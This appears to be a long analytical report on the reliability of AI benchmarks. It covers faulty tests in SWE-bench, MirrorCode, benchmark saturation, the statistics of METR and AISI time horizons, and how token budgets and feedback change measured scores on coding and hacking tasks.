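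OpenAI described the faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or human. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score more than 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing only about 25 tasks, so it must have solved at least 57 of the 82. It may have remembered the required details or guessed them from the style of the surrounding code, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the rise from about 80% to 95% is weak evidence of better programming.

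The faults distort scores in opposite directions. By Yu and colleagues' count, weak tests added about 17 points to the score of the top agent at the end of 2025. Unfair tests could have lowered that score by at most 16 points, if the agent failed all 82 affected tasks. The errors may therefore partly cancel in a single agent's score, but they don't necessarily cancel when agents are compared, because one may benefit more than another from weak tests or from memory.

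### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and Yu and colleagues report that the fixes average 107 lines across four files. Much of the code has a strict open-source licence, which is meant to make it less likely that AI developers have trained on it. In OpenAI's tests for memorisation, models recalled less of SWE-bench Pro than of SWE-bench Verified, and none could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

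In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. By then, the best models' score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes another audit, in which an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks and OpenAI checked them in two ways. In the first, AI agents ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and classed 249 as broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

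Unlike the 59.4%, this estimate comes from a check of the whole set. But neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the count leaves out any faults the filter missed. Broken tasks are also not all impossible, because OpenAI's categories include tests that check too little, which make a task easier to pass.

OpenAI stood to benefit if people stopped trusting the test, because its model was behind. Shortly before the audit, Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* reported scores of 80.3% for Anthropic's model and 58.6% for OpenAI's. The audit may still be right, but OpenAI chose the filter and the definition of "broken", so outside checks are important.

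Several outsiders had already found similar problems:

- The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude's help. In one task, users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one.
- A commenter on that post audited the whole set and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.
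- Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 tasks that at least one agent had passed. Scores on these tasks fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.
- The analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

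The LessWrong audit also found tests that require a wrong answer. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the condition "is not one of" mistakenly worked like "is one of". The project later fixed this, but the SWE-bench Pro task uses tests from before the fix. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so the condition should return "true", but the tests require "false".

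These checks make it very likely that SWE-bench Pro has serious faults, though none confirms the 30% figure. They also suggest that weak tests are a larger part of the problem than OpenAI's automated review indicated. OpenAI's engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while its agents did so in 4.1%. Because weak tests raise scores and strict ones lower them, nobody can yet say whether the 80.3% score is too high or too low.

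Running SWE-bench Pro independently doesn't fix its faulty tests. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, uses the same simple command-line scaffold for every model. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the Center still grades them with the same tests.

### Terminal-Bench and MirrorCode

In Terminal-Bench, the agent instead has to complete a task through a computer's command line, such as setting up a web server that answers requests in a certain way. The computer keeps its state from one command to the next, so early mistakes can cause problems later. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran 86 tasks from version 2.0 at AISI and found that scores kept rising as token budgets increased well beyond the usual limits.

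Each Terminal-Bench task comes with its own tests, which the agent passes or fails. The instructions specify a result, such as a working server, so the tests can check whether the server gives the right answers without requiring a particular function name. This removes one common reason for rejecting correct solutions. But tests can still be too weak, since one that sends only a single request could accept a server that fails on the next.

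In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced MirrorCode, a test developed with METR that departs further from SWE-bench. The agent has to rebuild an entire existing program without seeing its code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including command-line utilities, cryptography tools and software for biologists. The agent gets the documentation and some example inputs, and it can run the original program any number of times. For example, it can run the program on an empty file to find out how the program handles one.

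The evaluator then runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of inputs and compares its output with the original's. Every output must match exactly. On average, the agent never sees 34% of these tests, so it can't pass by storing a list of known answers. Scoring runs on a separate system without the original program, which prevents the agent from submitting a program that just calls the original.

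This design largely avoids the strict-test problem. The required behaviour is exact, but the agent can discover it by running the original program, and it can organise its code and name its functions freely. The large number of tests also makes it harder for a wrong program to pass. But the tests check only what the program does, so one that behaves correctly would get full marks even if nobody could maintain it.

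MirrorCode reduces the problem of memorisation but does not eliminate it, because models have probably seen the original open-source programs in training. Agents have no internet access, and on Epoch AI's leaderboard they write each program in two languages, usually Go and the much rarer Ada. A model that had memorised the original code would therefore often have to translate it. Epoch AI also screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

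At the launch, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and no model could rebuild the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI has since started a leaderboard that leaves out the smallest programs and allows up to ten billion tokens per attempt. Its scores are not comparable with those in the original paper.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare case in a command that edits dates. Under MirrorCode's rules this is a failure, although Epoch AI reasonably calls the program near-perfect. The score of 56% may therefore understate how often models produce programs that would be useful in practice.

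Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. The estimate fits METR's finding that models can complete increasingly long tasks, but it isn't fully independent support, since METR also funded the project (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). The range is also too wide to determine a time horizon, because it spans about three doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates.

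## What happens to a measurement when models solve nearly every task?

Claude Fable 5 failed only about 25 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Evaluators call such a test saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models' scores are too close to separate statistically and are near the highest score that models seem able to reach. If the best scores are close together but low, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because later models may still pull ahead.

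By this measure, nearly half of 60 widely used language benchmarks were saturated, older ones more often than newer ones. The exact share depends on a cautious assumption that Akhtar and colleagues make to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. They treat a benchmark of n tasks as if it had only √n, so SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks would count as 22. When they used the full number of tasks, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same saturation category (of five).

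Among the 60 benchmarks, those with private test data were no more resistant to saturation than public ones. If that finding holds, METR's practice of keeping about 85% of its tasks private would not make its measurements more resistant either. But the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

### Why a time horizon suffers more than a percentage

A measured success rate becomes more precise as it approaches 100%. If a model's true success rate on a kind of task is p, and an evaluator tests it on n independent tasks, the measured rate has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 percentage points when p is 50% and about 1 point when p is 99%.

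A time horizon has no ceiling at 100. Rearranging METR's logistic curve gives the 50% horizon, h, from the success rate on tasks of length t:

log₂ h = log₂ t + (1/b) ln(p/(1 − p))

The last term grows without limit as p approaches 1. Its standard error, in doublings, is approximately 1/(b√(np(1 − p))). With n = 100 tasks of equal length and a slope b of 0.41, about that of Claude Opus 4.6, the standard error is half a doubling when p is 50% and two and a half doublings when p is 99%. The horizon estimate is therefore five times less precise at 99% than at 50%, even though the success rate itself is measured five times more precisely. In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate the slope, which adds to the uncertainty.

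If a model solves every task, no finite horizon fits the results best. On the same curve, a horizon of 100 hours implies 78% success on 12-hour tasks, 1,000 hours implies 93%, and 10,000 hours implies 98%. Each longer horizon fits a perfect record better, so a program that maximises the likelihood will keep raising the horizon.

Failures on short tasks flatten the curve, which makes the 50% horizon even longer, as happened with Opus 4.6. METR found no similarly large effect for any other model, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of the suite. If a model does as well on long tasks as on short ones, the curve is flat and has no horizon.

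Evaluators can only partly constrain the fit. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 was counterproductive for strong models because it also flattened their curves. Giving all models the same slope helps when a model fails at least a few long tasks, but the estimated horizon is still infinite for a model with no failures.

### AISI's six longest tasks

AISI's narrow suite includes six tasks that take experts at least eight hours. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 also solved the remaining task on every attempt without the cap.

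A model that fails many tasks of this kind could still solve six out of six by luck. If a model can solve a share p of all such tasks, its chance of solving six independent ones is p⁶, which is 5% when p is about 61%. Mythos Preview's results are therefore compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 61%. If GPT-5.5's remaining task is counted as a failure, the same method gives a lower limit of 42%.

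The table shows how much the horizon depends on the true rate, assuming that the long tasks take 12 hours and the slope is 0.41.

| True success rate on 12-hour tasks | Chance of solving six out of six | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 5% | 2.4 hours | 25 hours |
| 80% | 26% | 12 hours | 125 hours |
| 90% | 53% | 47 hours | 490 hours |
| 95% | 74% | 167 hours | 1,700 hours |
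| 99% | 94% | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |

These are not estimates for Mythos Preview, because AISI's fit also uses its shorter tasks and the slope comes from METR's software tests. A steeper slope of 0.6 would narrow the range of 50% horizons, but the range would still run from 20 to 2,400 hours. On a simple percentage scale, the uncertainty runs only from 61% to 100%.

#### Why more runs do not help

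Ten runs of each of the six tasks would produce 60 successes, but on only six different tasks. Treating the runs as 60 different tasks would make the model seem highly reliable, with a lower 95% confidence bound of about 95% on its success rate (0.05^(1/60)).

Suppose a model always solves 61% of long hacking tasks and never solves the other 39%. An evaluator who picks six tasks at random has a 5% chance of picking only ones the model can solve, and repeating the tasks does not change that chance. With six such tasks, the model would succeed in every run, whether there were 60 or 600. Those runs would measure how reliably it solves the six tasks, but the evaluator would need to add more tasks to find out whether it can also solve others.

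METR's data suggest that real models behave partly like this. Nguyen and Fithian grouped each model's repeated runs on a task into a set and checked how often every run in a set had the same result. If runs were independent and succeeded at the rate the fitted curve predicts, about 60% of sets would have matching results, but 83% did. A second run therefore often repeats what the evaluator learned from the first.

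The 61% limit also holds only if the six tasks are independent. If they are so similar that they provide only as much information as four independent tasks, the limit falls to 47%. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models than the current six.

### METR's "at least 16 hours"

METR's software suite is larger than AISI's but also has few very long tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview has a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours. METR called measurements in this range "unstable" and stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

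The small number of long tasks helps explain the wide interval. When METR resamples its roughly 80 task families, each family is missing from about 37% of the draws. The horizon rises sharply when a draw omits a family of long tasks that the model failed, and falls when a draw includes that family twice. The upper end of the interval is also an extrapolation, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

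A few tasks had already strongly affected the result for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the 34 public tasks reduced its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. METR attributes the drop to the model's high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks. In simple checks, METR found no sign that the model had memorised those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

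### Lower bounds, rankings and growth rates

A saturated suite still provides a lower bound on a model's ability. Even if Mythos Preview's time horizon is only 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, it is more than twice GPT-5's. AISI's results imply, at the usual confidence level, that Mythos Preview solves at least about three in five tasks like the six longest in AISI's suite.

The bound in hours is less certain than the bound on success, because AISI has few human completion times for these tasks and may have overestimated how long people take to do them.

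Saturation hides small differences between the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differed on only one of AISI's six longest tasks, and that difference disappeared without the token cap, so these tasks provide no evidence that either model is better. On METR's suite, the interval for Mythos Preview includes the 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6. METR said its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but could not measure precisely how much better it was.

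The current rate of progress is even harder to measure, because it depends on the difference between two uncertain horizons. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview about two months later. If the horizon rose from 12 to 16 hours in that time, it was doubling every 4.8 months. If it rose to 55 hours, it was doubling in less than a month, and if Mythos Preview's horizon was really 8.5 hours, the horizon had fallen. These calculations treat the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 as exact, although it is also uncertain.

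### The cost of longer tasks

When models solve nearly every task, evaluators can add longer ones, and METR has done this twice. In January 2026, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 then fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

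Much of the cost comes from timing people. About four people typically attempt each of METR's tasks. Timing 30 new 40-hour tasks this way would take 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work for one person. Some attempts would produce no completion time, because people also fail. In a note about the method's limits, METR called both building the tasks and timing people "super expensive".

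METR has therefore relied on estimates, rather than measured human times, for most long tasks. Its January suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only 5 of them. The original suite had 14 such tasks, and METR had human times for 6. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

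Random errors in task lengths also inflate the 50% horizons of models that can solve the tasks listed as longest in a suite. METR calculates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high.

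METR tried to estimate the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction made little difference for models before Opus 4.5. A less speculative check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%.

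Building long tasks also takes time, and models improve meanwhile. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR said it was already building tasks longer than the eight hours that covered most of its original suite. It published its update with far longer tasks a year later. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, so a suite with room for an eightfold improvement when work begins may have none left by the time it is ready.

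#### Can evaluators avoid timing people?

*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a cheaper approach, which uses models' performance on a task to estimate how long it would take people. It finds that the 80% horizon doubles about every six or seven months, close to METR's original rate for the 50% horizon. But a task that every model solves provides little information about its difficulty, so the method still needs tasks that some models fail.

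Such methods also depend on a stable relationship between a task's difficulty and the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian found that this relationship was flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and they warn that it could flatten again somewhere beyond 30 hours.

Evaluators could report ability on an abstract scale rather than in hours, as CAISI does. They could then add hard tasks without timing people on them. Nguyen and Fithian calculated such scores from METR's data, and after rescaling, the scores almost matched METR's time horizons. But readers would lose the intuitive unit, and a model that solved every task would still have no finite score.

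### Harder suites and broken series

Changing the tasks also changes the measured trend. METR's January revision kept 155 of the 170 original tasks, corrected or clarified 53 of those, and added 73 new ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old suite and 3.6 minutes on the new one, while GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one.

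These two models are extreme examples, and the intervals around their horizons are wide. Across all models since 2023, the estimated doubling time is about a fifth shorter with the new suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better overall. But a reader who combined early models' results from the old suite with later models' results from the new one would mistake some of the effect of changing the tasks for progress.

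Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing the same models on both suites. This becomes harder as models age, because developers withdraw them and some models don't work with newer scaffolds. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models for its new suite.

Switching to a completely new test makes results even harder to compare with earlier ones. AISI's Zero Energy and Irregular's FrontierCyber set harder tasks, but neither continues a time-horizon series. Models may also solve a harder test quickly. They solved Zero Energy "the first time we used it", according to an AISI statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

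Tests can also be so hard that they don't distinguish between models. METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. That is evidence of a weakness, but if every model scores zero, the task can't show which is closest to succeeding. Evaluators tracking progress need tasks that current models sometimes solve, and these are the most likely to become too easy within a year or two.

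### Keeping a series alive with a token cap

An evaluator can also keep the old tasks and make them harder to complete, as AISI does with its token cap and simple scaffold. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

AISI acknowledges that capped results understate what models can do. They probably understate the rate of improvement too, because recent models benefit more from larger budgets. If a larger budget multiplied an old model's horizon by 1.5 and a new model's by 3, the capped results would understate the growth between them by a factor of two. A capped horizon is therefore useful for comparing models at a fixed budget, but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

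The cap has also nearly stopped limiting the results, since Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks despite it. AISI could lower the cap, but it would have to retest older models to keep the series consistent. A lower cap would also make the results depend more on how efficiently a model works and less on the hardest problem it can solve.

Using a higher success rate also delays saturation. With a slope of 0.41, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, and METR has many more tasks of about that length. The 80% horizon would have to double more than three times to reach 16 hours. But noise in task lengths biases the 80% horizon downwards, and occasional failures at easy tasks affect it heavily. AISI already focuses on the 80% horizon, and the upper limits of its estimates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are still very high.

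No single test can both stay the same for years and show the most that new models can do. AISI therefore uses its capped suite to follow the trend and allows up to 100 million tokens on cyber ranges to see how far models can get.

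## How much does the token budget change the result?

According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' 80% time horizon on its narrow suite is roughly 2 hours with the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens and roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The increase is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months.

### Success as a curve

An evaluator can measure the effect of a budget by recording how many tokens each attempt uses before it succeeds. Suppose an agent attempts a task five times with a cap of 10 million tokens. One attempt succeeds after 1 million tokens, another after 3 million and a third after 9 million. The other two reach the cap without succeeding. The success rate is 20% at a budget of 2 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

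Doing the same for every task gives a cumulative success curve. If attempt i first succeeds after κᵢ tokens, the success rate at budget t is the share of the N attempts for which κᵢ is no larger than t:

S(t) = (1/N) × (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t)

The curve of success rate against token budget can't fall, because an attempt that succeeds within 3 million tokens also succeeds within 5 million. If the curve is still rising at the cap, a larger budget would probably have produced more successes. The score at the cap is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, apart from chance error in a small number of attempts. Even if the curve is flat, a different scaffold or a fresh attempt might still succeed, so the model has not necessarily reached its limit.

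### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use 10 million tokens on one attempt or split them into ten attempts of 1 million each. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has learned and correct its mistakes, while several short attempts let it start again with a different idea.

Long attempts use tokens quickly because the scaffold resends the record of the attempt to the model at every turn. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro take about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns about 16 million. By that estimate, five times as many turns use about 34 times as many tokens, and much of the larger budget is probably used to process earlier turns again.

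Compaction keeps the record short enough for the model to read. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier turns and the scaffold replaced them with the summary. The agent can then continue until the token budget runs out, but it may lose a detail it needs later, such as a password from a file it read early on.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that shared the same total budget. On Terminal-Bench, with 10 million tokens, models solved 65.7% of tasks in one long attempt and 72.0% in at least one of ten short attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 30 million tokens, the figures were 67.3% and 70.1%. The short attempts did better only when the total was near these caps, because with smaller totals each one ended too early. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude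 Opus 4.6 did worse on Terminal-Bench when its budget was split.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, let four agents use up to 100 million tokens on tasks with continuous scores, such as making a program faster. They compared the agents' progress with what repeated fresh attempts would achieve. Among n + m independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of the other m with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale, which comes from chess ratings, this is an advantage of 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points, or 400 points for ten times as many attempts.

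At first, several of the agents improved faster than fresh attempts would have, because they built on their own work. After the first few compactions, they improved no faster than fresh attempts, and eventually more slowly. On a puzzle about packing shapes together, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 did best when three sessions shared the 100 million tokens. Three sessions beat ten short ones by 355 points and a single long one by 264 points, which means they would find a better solution than the single session about 82% of the time.

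The best way to split a token budget across attempts varies between tasks, and Liu and colleagues could not predict it without measuring the curve first. But their results suggest that even a very long single attempt can understate what a model could achieve with the same number of tokens split across several attempts.

### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They tested six of the models on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical questions). They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones.

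Each model made five attempts per task. On the five main benchmarks, it made five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. To avoid loops, the study ended an attempt if another model classified the agent's answers as essentially the same at least three times in a row.

The table shows how much the average score rose when the token budget increased from what published tests usually allow to AISI's much larger cap. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end.

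| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's cap (tokens) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

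AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Its other comparison seems to show almost no gain on these benchmarks. The results differ mainly because the comparisons start from different budgets. On Terminal-Bench, the starting budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the longest time limit, 3.3 hours, but the median limit is 15 minutes. The usual budget for most tasks is therefore much smaller, and the gain over normal practice is probably larger than 1.3 points.

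On SWE-Bench Pro, the curve is almost flat above 16 million tokens, but few attempts used the whole budget, so a larger one could not have helped most of them. With feedback, only 0.3% of attempts ran out of tokens, while 31% ended because the agent kept submitting equivalent answers. The flat curve shows that these agents stopped producing new solutions, but they might still have found some with a scaffold that pushed them to try other approaches.

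Scores levelled off earliest on HealthBench, where all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. In HealthBench, the model has no tools and can only reread its answer.

Ten shorter attempts still raised the share of HealthBench questions that models answered to a set standard from 50% to 78%. Some of this gain may come from grading errors, because only the best of the ten answers counts, and an answer marked too high is more likely to come out best. Another language model marks the answers, and McFadyen and colleagues found that its marks were too high about as often as they were too low. They argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average but not of the highest of ten marks.

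All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, as were three of the five models on The Last Ones at 100 million. The scores on both sets of hacking tasks therefore understate what most of the models could do.

Newer models also made better use of large budgets. On the capture-the-flag tasks and Terminal-Bench, they solved harder tasks, succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. These gains are averages, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

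### Does telling the model whether it is right inflate the score?

With feedback, the scaffold reported to the agent whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first correct one. Without feedback, it confirmed only that it had saved each answer. The table shows how many percentage points models gained between their first submission and the end of the attempt.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
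|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Feedback added 2 to 4 points on four of the benchmarks and 16 on Humanity's Last Exam. Its effect on eventual success was statistically significant only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models with feedback improved from about 24% on their first answer to about 50%, partly because they could rule out wrong answers one by one. Only someone who already knew the answer could give this feedback, so the 50% greatly overstates how useful the models would be on a new question.

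The scores without feedback are also generous, because the study counts an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even if the agent later replaced it. Scoring each attempt by a single submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept a correct solution once they had found it. A programmer could therefore get most of the improvement on SWE-Bench Pro without knowing the hidden tests.

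Repeated attempts raise a similar problem, because somebody has to pick out the successful one. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, using the answer key to choose the best of three runs raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra by 4.5 points. Combining the runs without the key changed the average by between −0.2 and +0.5 points, although three runs cost three times as much as one.

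AISI ran its hacking tests only with feedback, so its results can't show how much the feedback raised the scores. The effect is probably small, because a real attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked, for example by trying a stolen password. Feedback from hidden tests is less realistic for programming than for hacking, because a programmer often can't tell whether a repair is complete. A fault may appear only months later.

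### What larger budgets change on hacking tasks

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study of larger token budgets. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens.

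Long attacks depend even more on the budget. AISI reported in July that no model it had tested had finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced a relative increase in progress on its ranges of up to 59%. Opus 4.6, for example, went from an average of 9.8 steps on The Last Ones to about 16.

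In AISI's tests on this range, better models made a much larger difference than bigger budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps. Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed almost six times as many with the same budget.

#### How reliable is the 14-hour horizon?

The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. In May, AISI could not calculate horizons without the 2.5-million-token cap. For the July estimates, it used a penalised fit, which can keep the horizon finite but makes the estimate depend partly on the penalty's strength. It's safer to conclude that the best models solve most of the suite with 50 million tokens than that their horizon is exactly 14 hours.

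AISI describes another recent model whose horizon rose from around 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to around 4 hours at 50 million. Both values lie within the range of AISI's task lengths, so this sixfold increase is better evidence that the budget matters.

#### A trend that is 60% steeper

The budget also changes the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in the 80% horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. At the higher budget, the horizon therefore doubled about 1.6 times as often, so each doubling took about 63% as long.

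AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months can't simply be divided by 1.6 to get a horizon doubling time of 2.9 months, because the two results cover different models. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024 and ends before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The 60% comparison covers roughly July 2025 to July 2026, judging by the 3 July publication date of MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The newer models may already have had a different doubling time at 2.5 million tokens, and the budget may have had a smaller effect on the older ones.

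The 60% figure is also uncertain because few models lead the field in any one year, and the newest were close to the limit of the suite at the higher budget. The direction of the effect is better supported, because McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models gained more from extra tokens on several other benchmarks.

#### Lyptus's second attempts

GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon on Lyptus's tasks rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the token budget increased from 2 million to 10 million, but the larger budget may not explain the whole rise. According to an unsigned web summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the higher figure comes from rerunning only the tasks that the model had failed.

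If so, the increase mixes two effects. The model had more tokens, but it also got another attempt at every task it had failed, without having to repeat the ones it had solved. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, rerunning its failures once with the same budget would raise its success rate to 75% on average.

If attempts are independent, a model given a second chance succeeds half the time on tasks where a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time. With the slopes of 0.6 and 0.41 used in earlier examples, those tasks are about 2.8 to 4.4 times as long as the model's original time horizon. Second attempts could therefore explain all of the 3.4-fold increase that Lyptus measured, but they probably explain much less, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Rerunning the failures with the original 2 million tokens would show how much of the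 increase came from the larger budget.

### Why a low cap removes the longest tasks first

AISI compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. The data cover 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. Longer tasks needed more tokens, approximately following a power law:

tokens = A × Tᵃ

Here T is the human time in hours, A is the number of tokens for a one-hour task and a is the exponent, which AISI estimates at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If a is 1, a task that takes people twice as long needs twice as many tokens. If a is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

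Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens. A 20-hour task would then need about 16 million (2 million × 20^0.7) at the low end of the range and 40 million (2 million × 20) at the high end. The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, fits this example well, since no model had finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

In the same example, a cap of 2.5 million tokens stops agents from solving any task that takes a person longer than about 75 to 83 minutes, even if they would have solved it with more tokens. An evaluator who looks only at the success rates would see good results on short tasks and failures on long ones, and could easily mistake the effect of the cap for a limit of the model.

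Token use on real tasks varies widely around the power law. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more with under 2.5 million tokens per attempt. In the example, an eight-hour task would need between 9 and 16 million. Those six tasks may need unusually few tokens for their length, or newer models may be more efficient. Either way, evaluators can't use the formula to calculate a safe budget for a particular task.

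The true exponent may also be higher than the measured one, because AISI can include a task only if some agent solved it within the budget. Long tasks that need many tokens are therefore more likely to be missing, which makes long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they do.

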